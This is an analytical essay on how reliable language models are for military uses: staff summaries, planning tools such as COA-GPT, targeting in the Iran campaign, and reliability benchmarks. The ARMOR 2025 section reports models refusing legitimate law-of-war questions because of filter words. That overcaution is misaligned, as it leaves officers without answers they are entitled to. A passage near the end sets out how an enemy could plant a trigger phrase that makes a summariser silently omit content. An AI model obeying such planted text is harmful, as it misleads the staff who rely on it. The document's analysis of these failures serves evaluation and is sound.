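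The wording of predictions also matters. Probasco and colleagues prefer a statement that unrest followed in 90% of the past cases with the same indicators, rather than "There is a 90% chance of an uprising," which sounds like knowledge of the future. Citing past cases invites the reader to ask how many there were and whether this one is similar.

The human check can also weaken. Language models may invent reasons for a recommendation, and these tend to match what the user expects. Operators may defer to the machine, and their organisation may encourage them to. Probasco and colleagues cite a press report about Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. According to that report, people supervised the output extensively before October 2023, but a policy change afterwards removed much of the case-by-case checking.

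If the report is right, relying on limits has a weakness, because the Israeli military could drop the checks by changing its policy, without altering the software. A test with careful reviewers provides little evidence of how the same system would perform with hurried ones, so a change in how people supervise it should trigger a new test, just as new weights would.

The five recommendations that Probasco and colleagues make all concern people:

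- Commanders set criteria for when a unit may use the system and when it must stop.
- Operators train and qualify, with rigorous examinations for systems involved in lethal decisions.
- Units show repeatedly, through certification, that they can carry out the commander's intent with the system.
- Each unit has an AI safety officer.
- Units record incidents and harms, and armed forces publish some of the reports.

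Testing the system and limiting its use are sensible extensions of how armed forces already handle weapons and accidents. The paper contains no trial of these measures, so it cannot show how many errors they would prevent.

A supplier, Anthropic, made a similar distinction between uses in February 2026. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Claude was already being used for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, but considered frontier systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which select and engage targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical, and said the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the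 models more reliable.

Amodei gave no error rates and no threshold for models to meet, so his statement is an expert opinion, and he has an interest in the matter because Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution. The company also risked a great deal by taking this position, since the department was threatening to drop it and label it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026. The models he was describing have since been replaced, and only new tests could show whether his judgement still holds.

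### Finding the people to do it

Defining uses, holding back data and repeating tests all take skilled people. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon carries out "Responsible AI", its programme for putting the five principles into practice. According to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, a month after a new strategy required it to speed up adoption.

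Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The council through which the services and agencies coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, adds that officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that in those months they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve.

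The council had resumed meeting but still had no charter setting out who does what. GAO recommended that the department define the council's roles and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage, and the department agreed. This could take time, judging by the department's response to an older GAO recommendation that it set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. In 2024 the department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish. A year later it had given GAO no update.

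These figures show that the Pentagon let its main forum for shared problems lapse just as language models were spreading through the department. They do not measure how many people test AI, because the services carry out most of the programme themselves and a different office handles operational testing. The UK Ministry of Defence also had gaps when it issued JSP 936. It described its rules as in many ways an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development, and it had not yet set out what skills AI-specific jobs require.

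A shortage of testers strengthens the practical case for keeping a system fixed. A team that needs two weeks for a full regression test can keep up with a model that changes twice a year but will fall behind one that changes every week. Under JSP 936, the armed force must not adopt the AI if testing leaves too much uncertainty for the application. A brigade without testers could still use a language model for its morning page, where staff can check the output against forty reports, and keep that page away from the officers who select targets.

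## The case for letting models reason and adapt

Waiting for testers is also risky, because the enemy can change tactics in the meantime. If insurgents start hiding mines in roadside rubbish in March, a model that passed its tests in January and can't take in new information will give outdated advice until its next release. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that the department used to keep soldiers at a distance from development, and that its programmes too often delivered tools that were "obsolete upon arrival or solved the wrong problems".

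Planning also depends on revision. Staff officers draft several options, the commander criticises them, and the staff revise them. If she says she wants only the scouts on the northern bridge, she may be adding something the staff could not have known, such as how many casualties she will accept. Johansson and Riihonen treated the need for corrections as a defect in the model. That is fair when the model has got a fact wrong, but no planner can get the first draft right if the commander decides what she wants only after seeing it. If the tool can't take her correction, she has to rewrite the plan by hand or use a worse one.

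A strict buyer could answer that she should start a new session and include the correction in a complete set of instructions, an approach that the experiments on long conversations also support. This would keep much of the benefit. But the model would still adapt to what she typed, so the buyer would have given up the demand that it be right the first time.

### How COA-GPT drafts and revises a plan

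Goecks and Waytowich (2024), two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, built a planner that works this way. They presented it in *COA-GPT* at a NATO symposium a year before Johansson and Riihonen's paper. COA stands for course of action, a plan that gives each unit a task. The planner used GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind the Copilot in the later study.

The standing instructions tell the model that it is a military commander's assistant. They include short excerpts from doctrine, such as the forms of manoeuvre, and list the two commands the model may give: move to a point and attack anything on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. The commander then supplies the mission, the terrain and a list of every known unit with its position.

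The model writes several plans. Under the template, it must first explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and clearly different from the others, and then give every friendly unit one command, so the explanation serves as a short chain of thought. The commander picks a plan and comments on it in ordinary language, and the model revises it until she approves. All of this is in-context learning, so her comments don't change the model's weights.

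Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. In their scenario, Operation TigerClaw, 16 friendly units must cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A side earns ten points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit it destroys. It loses ten for each of its own units that is destroyed or retreats over a bridge.

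The COA-GPT paper compares its system with programs that learned the scenario by reinforcement learning, the best of which needed 112,000 simulated battles. It also compares the system with a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. The expert gave orders throughout each game, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start.

To keep the comparison fair, every plan got the same two comments. The first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to send only the scouts to one bridge and split the other ground units into two groups to attack the enemy artillery.

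For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each ten times. Even without comments, the text-only version beat all the learned programs on average, while a version that also received a map image only matched them. Each round of comments raised the average score and narrowed the spread of scores. The best version came within 3.4% of the human's average. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because it could not adjust its orders during the battle, while the human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units.

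The narrower spread is awkward for Johansson and Riihonen because user feedback made the results more consistent in this experiment. But the researchers knew the scenario and had written sensible comments in advance, and identical comments push different plans towards the same design. They did not test a mistaken comment, such as one that sends the tanks over the wrong bridge. They also did not try putting the two comments in the first message, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of revising a draft from the benefit of better instructions.

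The COA-GPT study is also early work on a small scale. The game is mostly deterministic, so running one plan ten times adds little to a sample of five. The enemy held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol. The scoring is crude, because a plan that lost one friendly unit for every enemy unit it destroyed would break even on losses, and few commanders would accept that trade. Goecks and Waytowich write that COA-GPT adapts to new forces and terrain without retraining, but left testing this to future work.

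Some later planning systems check their drafts in a simulator instead of relying on a knowledgeable commander. *IFPV* (2026) uses four agents, called Pathfinder, Analyst, Planner and Validator, to turn a commander's intent into orders. A separate part of the system tests the plan against a simulated adversary and measures how well it performs. The test supplies the outside signal that models seem to need to correct their own errors, though a plan that beats a simulated enemy may still fail against a real one. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), published in November, found that software can simulate tactical outcomes in real time or near real time. Its full evaluation, including in-person trials, is still under way.

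### Orders to move faster

The Department of War (2026) did not wait for such evaluations before issuing its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum from the Secretary of War, on 9 January 2026. The memorandum directs the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". The department also wants to gather feedback from operators within days and release updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

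The memorandum says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, AI researchers' term for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, and offers no evidence for the comparison. The claim is plausible for the brigade's summariser, since staff lose time every month they work without it and a careful reader can catch many of its mistakes. It is much harder to accept for software that chooses missile targets.

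The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate where they hold back rapid fielding. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any non-statutory requirement, which could include parts of the department's own testing rules. Officials must measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the memorandum does not require error rates.

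In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) added pressure to adopt AI by directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It also called for more assurance, with a testing requirement and a rule that no company may be able to materially modify a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

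The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". No language model meets this definition if it is read literally, but "as required" leaves room to set an acceptable error rate. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It also included plans for a test range for national security AI.

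An armed force could follow both documents if its testers were fast enough. A two-week regression test would take up about half of the 30 days, and fixing any faults would take more time. The Pentagon has been slower. Tucker reports that work on a version of ChatGPT for sensitive unclassified information began in February and that an OpenAI official expected it in early July, but it reached GenAI.mil only on 31 August. That was the product's first approval, so later versions may take less time.

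### Half a million daily users

GenAI.mil has still spread quickly. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the site, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Mazol put the number of users at the start of the second Trump administration at roughly 80,000. A day later, Graham reported two million users in one week, which is more than Mazol's total, so officials may be counting different things.

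These figures are good evidence of demand, because people rarely return every day to a tool they find useless, but poor evidence of accuracy, because users count a wrong answer as a success if they don't notice the mistake. In May, Stanley reported 1.2 million users and just over 30,000 people trained, or about one in forty, so many users may not know what to look for.

The site's clearance for sensitive but unclassified data, which Vincent identifies as Impact Level 5, doesn't settle the matter either. The clearance concerns how securely the system stores a report, and a model can still summarise a secure report badly. Mazol said the department will also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where mistakes could matter more.

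When the site launched, the Department of War said checking Gemini's answers against Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable". Web search did not stop Copilot from citing irrelevant pages, and it would not help with the brigade's forty unpublished reports.

### Claude in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, is the most prominent reported use of a language model in combat, but accounts disagree about what the model did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a similar account from the Washington Post, in which Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates.

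Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, as an add-on that helps an operator coordinate Maven's other software but does not itself recommend targets. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any language model. If this account is right, the pace of the strikes is very weak evidence of how well language models perform.

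Staff used language models heavily somewhere in Maven. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens. A Pentagon spokesperson said the system can summarise intelligence reports and draft courses of action, but the department declined to give specific examples from the war.

Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting from "days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours, which may refer to a different step in the process. He believes the technology works and that the question now is how to spread it to three million users. His statement contains no error rates, and a count of targets struck does not show how many were the right ones. To judge reliability, investigators would need to know how many of the proposed targets were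 valid, and how many of the invalid ones human reviewers caught.

On the first day of the campaign, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls AI's part in the strike unclear. The school had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and American intelligence maps were out of date. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but no one acted on the note and the relevant systems were not connected.

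People who favour faster adoption can argue that a model able to read every analyst's note might have found this one. But a model without access to the note would have worked from the outdated entry, however well it reasoned. Defense One draws the opposite lesson from the strike, arguing that Maven let officers choose targets faster than they could check them.

### Comparing models with human staffs

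The Minab strike also shows that human organisations can fail badly. Breaking Defense quotes Stanley's argument that humans and machines each make mistakes alone, and that the best combination of the two would make fewer. Supporters of adaptable models can add that the strict buyer demands a consistency no staff has ever delivered. Two officers who read the same forty reports will write different pages, and one officer may write differently at four in the morning than at noon.

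The US Air Force came closest to directly comparing human staff with software in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, human staff produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The software was about 400 times as fast per plan, but a general on the project said that some of its plans would not have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* rated the software's accuracy as equal to that of humans. It also said that in one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

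The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, human staff took around 19 minutes and only 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best software took less than a minute, and 97% of its options met that standard. The colonel in charge said his team saw no hallucinations, according to an official Air Force article quoted by Breaking Defense (2026).

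These results undermine the assumption that human planning is a safe standard, but they are weak evidence about language models because the published accounts mention only "AI systems" and "algorithms", without saying that these were language models. The 97% figure is also for the best system, while the 48% figure is for the human staff generally. A fair test would compare the best system with the best human planners, or the average of each.

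Human analysts can also outperform AI. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, against 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. That software recognises images, so the figures don't apply to language models either, but they show that an average can hide much lower accuracy in some conditions.

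To compare the brigade's summariser with its staff, researchers would have the model and several officers summarise the same forty reports under the same instructions. Each officer would repeat the task some weeks later with the place names changed, so that the researchers could measure each officer's consistency as well as the differences between officers. The model would repeat the task as often as the officers. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each page would count serious errors, such as leaving out the family in the farmhouse. Another group of officers would use the model under time pressure, as the brigade would in practice. If only a few pages in a thousand contain such errors, the researchers would need thousands of pages from each group.

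A model would not be interchangeable with a brigade staff even if both had the same error rate. Among twenty brigades, each with its own staff, one staff may notice what another overlooks. If all twenty use the same model with the same instructions, they may all overlook the same thing at the same time.

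## How much reliability is needed, and how reliable are current models?

An armed force can compare a model with its own officers to find out which makes fewer serious errors, but it still has to decide how many errors it can accept. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the example of a soldier in the field asking a language model how to set up a new piece of equipment. VentureBeat quotes him as saying he needed "five nines" of correctness (99.999%) for this, because a hallucinated instruction to connect the wrong parts could make the equipment blow up.

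Seven months later, he was leaving the job and the problem was still unsolved. He told a House committee that making language models accurate and valuable would be his successor's "biggest charge", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon's outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024).

### What five nines would mean

Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one wrong answer in 100,000. Engineers usually apply the phrase to telephone networks and data centres, where it allows about five minutes of downtime a year. How strict it is for a language model depends on how much the model produces.

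| Use | Outputs a day | Errors at 99% | Errors at 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brigade's morning page | 1 | One every 100 days | One every 274 years |
| Target proposals, at the pace of strikes on Iran | 340 | 3.4 a day | One every 294 days |
| One question from each daily GenAI.mil user | 500,000 | 5,000 a day | 5 a day |

Five nines (99.999% reliability) is far more than any commander needs for the morning page, but it would still mean five wrong answers a day if half a million people each asked one question about equipment daily. Martell seems to have understood this, since he also asked for "acceptability conditions" that would differ by use.

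Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a reliability claim must also state what counts as one task, what counts as a failure, and who will use the system under what conditions. Suppose the model's answer to a soldier contains twenty instructions, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. For 99.999% of such answers to be right, the model can make only one mistake in two million instructions. And if a misspelt part number and an explosion each count as one failure, the figure is a poor measure of danger.

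The requirement also depends on whether a person checks the model's output before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that it should rise with the system's autonomy. A system that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it acts alone. If a model is right 99.99% of the time and a reviewer catches nine in ten of its errors, the combined process reaches five nines (99.999%). That holds only if reviewers catch dangerous errors as often as trivial ones. Martell doubted that they do, pointing out that people like to use language models on subjects they don't know well, where telling right from wrong takes the most effort.

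### How many trials it takes

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each task. The chance that it gets through n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a model with failure rate p would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For five nines, p is 0.00001 and n comes to about 300,000.

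| Reliability to show | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one page a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 10 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 82 years |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 820 years |

One failure along the way does not sink the claim, but it raises the number of trials for five nines to about 474,000.

It is easy to produce 300,000 answers, and Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues collected about 380,000 in their study of nuclear escalation. Judging that many takes much more work. If an officer needs twenty minutes to check a page against forty reports, 300,000 pages take 100,000 hours, which is a year's work for fifty people. The officers would also have to make almost no mistakes. If they wrongly fail one good page in a thousand, they will report about 300 false failures, which somebody will have to check again.

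Zhao sets out when such a count supports a claim about future use. Testers must draw the tasks from the operational profile, the mix of tasks and conditions that users will meet. The trials must be independent, the configuration must stay fixed, and the judging must be accurate. If any of these requirements is not met, testers need a more complicated analysis, more evidence, or both.

Repeating a few tasks many times does not help much. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly ran agents (models that carry out a task in several steps with software tools) on the same tasks. For one Claude Sonnet model, 78% of the variation in scores came from differences between tasks and 22% from differences between runs. At that ratio, five runs of one task estimate the model's average about as precisely as 1.2 runs of different tasks. The brigade would need hundreds of thousands of different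 mornings to test on, which it doesn't have.

Zhao notes that testers can save some effort by concentrating on difficult cases and then weighting the results by how often such cases arise in real use. To do this, testers need to know that frequency.

### An enemy who picks the questions

In war, the enemy influences which cases arise. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each occur on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Nobody needs to fix such a fault in office software, but in war an enemy who discovers one can trigger it repeatedly.

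A phrase that makes the brigade's model drop a line from its summary of an intercepted radio message might occur by chance in one message in a million. A test with 300,000 random messages would probably miss it. An enemy who learns of the phrase will put it in every message he wants the staff to overlook. The test messages then no longer represent the messages the model receives, and its failures are no longer independent, because the same phrase works again the next day and in every other brigade that uses the model. Zhao treats resistance to attack as a security matter that needs its own analysis, and Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their tests. The summary will omit the family in the farmhouse whether the armed force classes the failure as one of security or of reliability.

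The battlefield also changes when no one is trying to fool the model. Suppose the brigade's model meets five nines on reports from farmland, and then 1% of reports start to come from a city, where the model gets 1% wrong. Those city reports alone add one error per 10,000 reports, ten times what five nines allows. Zhao's title follows from this kind of case, since two users of the same program can see different failure rates because they ask it different things.

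The Department of War wants suppliers' latest models in service within 30 days of release. A new model is also a new configuration, so testing starts again, and a tester would have to judge 10,000 answers a day to finish within those 30 days.

Other industries set targets that nobody could verify by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Aviation authorities also require flight-critical software to behave deterministically and set rules for how engineers develop and check it. Much of that assurance depends on understanding how the software works, and nobody yet understands language models in the same detail. It is sensible to want five nines for Martell's soldier, but testing alone can't verify a supplier's claim to have reached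 it on open-ended questions in wartime.

An armed force can show that a model meets a more modest reliability target on a narrow task. If the brigade's summariser processed about 300 representative pages without a serious omission, that would support a claim of 99% reliability, as long as the fighting stays the same.

### Long tasks, and succeeding every time

A model that works through many steps must be much more reliable at each step than it needs to be on the whole task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the result, a task of 70 steps succeeds with probability 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.495. To finish such a task 99% of the time, it can make only one mistake in about 7,000 steps on average.

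This calculation underestimates the success rate if the system can notice and repair its mistakes. A check at each step that catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes raises the success rate over 70 steps from 49% to 93%. The calculation can also overestimate the success rate, because an early mistake may make later ones more likely.

Test results can look very different depending on whether a model has to succeed once in several tries or every time. If a model has a 90% chance of success on a task, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, while the chance that it succeeds all five times is 0.9⁵, or 59%. So a supplier could advertise 99.999% reliability for a model that has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake when given the same job on five mornings.

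The chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts is a fair measure when a good attempt is easy to identify. A programmer, for example, can run five versions of a program and keep the one that passes its tests. The chance of succeeding every time is the right measure for the brigade's officer and for a weapon, because the officer would have to read the forty reports to pick the best of five summaries, and a weapon strike can't be retried.

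*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated rate of twenty successes in a row was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest such rate, at 47.5%. GPT-5.2 failed every run on 77 tasks and succeeded every run on 44. On the other 386, about three quarters of the total, its results varied between runs.

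GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, with 58.3%, but second on succeeding at a task twenty times in a row, with 46.9%. If it had had a 58% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded twenty times in a row on only about one task in 50,000. Its failures must therefore be mostly on the same tasks. This is better for an armed force than failures spread evenly across tasks, because testers can find the tasks the model fails and forbid its use for them.

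The same model showed this pattern in programming. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each task in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit all five times on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most from run to run on individual tasks, yet its overall score hardly moved because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. A buyer who repeated the whole test and saw nearly the same average would wrongly conclude that the model was consistent.

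### Four parts of reliability

A success rate leaves out much of what an armed force would want to know. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries judge reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents.

**Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. It also covers whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money. An auditor would care about the steps because an agent that reaches the right page by a different route each day is harder to investigate.

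**Robustness** is whether performance holds up despite changes that shouldn't matter. For example, a tool may time out, a database may return dates in a different format, or a user may phrase the same request differently.

**Predictability** is how well an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the pages it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence for every page, and is right on 70% of them, is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an officer decide which pages to check.

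Rabanser and colleagues measure **safety** by how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one with high-severity violations on 1%. Because averages hide rare disasters, they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a warning in its own right. An armed force should also examine the severe cases separately.

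Their formula for consistent outcomes is simple enough to work by hand. For each task, p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and the score is (2p̂ − 1)². The overall score is the average over all tasks. With five runs per task, these are the possible scores:

| Successes out of 5 | p̂ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

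Suppose two models try three kinds of report five times each. Model A succeeds five times on mine strikes, four times on ambushes and never on drone sightings. Its score is (1 + 0.36 + 1) / 3, or 0.79. Model B succeeds three times on each kind and scores 0.04. Both are right in nine runs out of fifteen, so their accuracy is 60%. The brigade could use Model A for mine strikes and keep it away from drone sightings, but it could not safely use Model B for any of the three.

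The formula in an earlier preprint mistakenly allowed a task only two scores, one when all the runs agreed and another when any of them differed, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Readers spotted the error, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it in the version they published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The corrected score is still too high for an erratic model when there are few runs. A coin toss should score 0, but over five tosses it averages 0.2, because five tosses cannot split evenly and sometimes split four to one or five to none by chance.

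### What Rabanser and colleagues found

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, which powered the Copilot that Johansson and Riihonen questioned, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In the other, τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

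Each agent did every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so most of the remaining variation did not come from random sampling. They also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and gave tools a 20% chance of failing.

Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, perhaps because an agent has fewer ways to go wrong in τ-bench's airline booking system than on the open web. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, though their accuracy improved faster than their reliability.

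Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a page of results that accompanies the study, gives an agent with 20% accuracy a score of 0.72 for consistent outcomes, slightly higher than the 0.70 for an agent with 71.5% accuracy. The weaker agent scored well mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. With five runs per task, a score of 0.70 means that between 53% and 69% of the tasks had the same outcome in every run. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.77 for the agent that leads its overall consistency table.

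Newer models had become better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. But on the GAIA benchmark, their discrimination, meaning how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, had not noticeably improved, and in some of the latest models it had got worse. If a model is well calibrated but discriminates poorly, a commander can estimate roughly how many of its answers are wrong but not which ones. Staff who checked only the pages where the model reported low confidence would miss many of the pages with errors.

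Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but several still made mistakes when a request was reworded. The rewordings were mild, such as lower-case letters, abbreviations and small typing errors, all of which a tired officer might produce. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Their most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has several limits as a guide for armed forces. It uses only two benchmarks, both civilian, and only 26 airline tasks. It also relied on another language model, GPT-4o, to judge violations. Rabanser and colleagues warn that running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

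*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) makes the good results for robustness less certain. It compared tasks in a clean environment with versions that added hazards. Across more than 200,000 runs, the success rate of the five strongest models on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were added. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even with four attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so a buyer who chose the top model on the clean tasks would have missed the one that handled hazards best.

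None of the 15 models in the Princeton study is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Suppliers may have made their newer models more consistent, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that OpenAI did. But Claude Fable 5.1's uneven runs show that a newer and more capable model is not always more consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the distinction between accuracy and consistency still matters because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, though they accept that a model that is always right would also be consistent. The distinction may also persist as models improve, because people give better models harder work, as when a brigade that trusts a model to write summaries soon asks it for a plan.

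### Tests with military material

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the law of war, which business tasks and airline bookings do little to measure. Its 519 multiple-choice questions come from American documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what mainly limits it. The right answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the unit must take feasible precautions.

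Twenty-one models answered the questions without examples or any prompt to reason first. The best, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4%, and the worst, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1%. The top eleven models were within 2.3 percentage points of each other. With only 519 questions, chance could move each score by about two points, so the order of those eleven means little.

An error rate of 4.6% is 4,600 times the maximum Martell would accept. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the questions are not a sample of what soldiers ask, and some concern paperwork, such as who must reply to a query about a general's financial disclosure. But it may also overstate the models' reliability. The questions offer three options, one of which closely follows the wording of the source, and a model that can pick out the proportionality rule may still misjudge an attack on a real village. Language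 models also wrote the questions, though people checked every one against the documents.

ARMOR 2025 also counted refusals as failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because words like "engage" set off their safety filters. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused some on the law of neutrality. Refusals were rare overall, but Johns and colleagues argue that they tend to occur in the highest-stakes situations. A refusal is less dangerous than a confident wrong answer because an officer will notice it, but it may delay an urgent decision.

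Most of the models in ARMOR 2025 date from 2025 or earlier, and the study favoured small ones that could run on equipment in the field. Larger, newer models would probably do better on recall questions.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which the model has to decide what to do. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, narrowed each to a local engagement, and removed the names of countries, places and weapons. They discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorized in training. In more than half the scenarios, one side is at least three times as strong as the other. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario.

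Nine models, ranging from leading commercial systems to small ones meant for field devices, recommended a course of action in each scenario. Li and colleagues scored each plan on its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and how well it preserved the force. A separate score measured how often the model followed the law in scenarios where it could have broken it, for example where fighters sheltered behind civilians or a military target stood next to a protected building.

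At worst, the small models broke the law in nearly 70% of cases, while the leading commercial models largely complied. Decisions got worse in complex terrain and when one side was much stronger. They got much worse when the researchers removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical details, or compressed the models to four bits per weight to fit on small devices. The models broke the law less often when they reasoned in writing first, which goes against the rule Johansson and Riihonen proposed.

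Li and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas. Zhao calls this debug testing, which looks for failures in order to fix them. The figure of nearly 70% therefore doesn't estimate how often such a model would break the law on an ordinary day. Acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use, also needs a sample of ordinary cases. Even a model that handled all 136 scenarios perfectly would have shown only that its failure rate on similar scenarios was below about 2.2%.

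WARBENCH warns buyers that the approved model in the data centre and the compressed version on a vehicle's computer may behave very differently, so testers have to test the version that soldiers will use.

### Inconsistent advice in a crisis

Multiple-choice tests can hide how much a model's advice varies, because the model has to pick from a short list. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let models answer in their own words as they advised an American president in a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. The researchers ran 20 simulations for each model and setting, and each simulation produced 20 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1.

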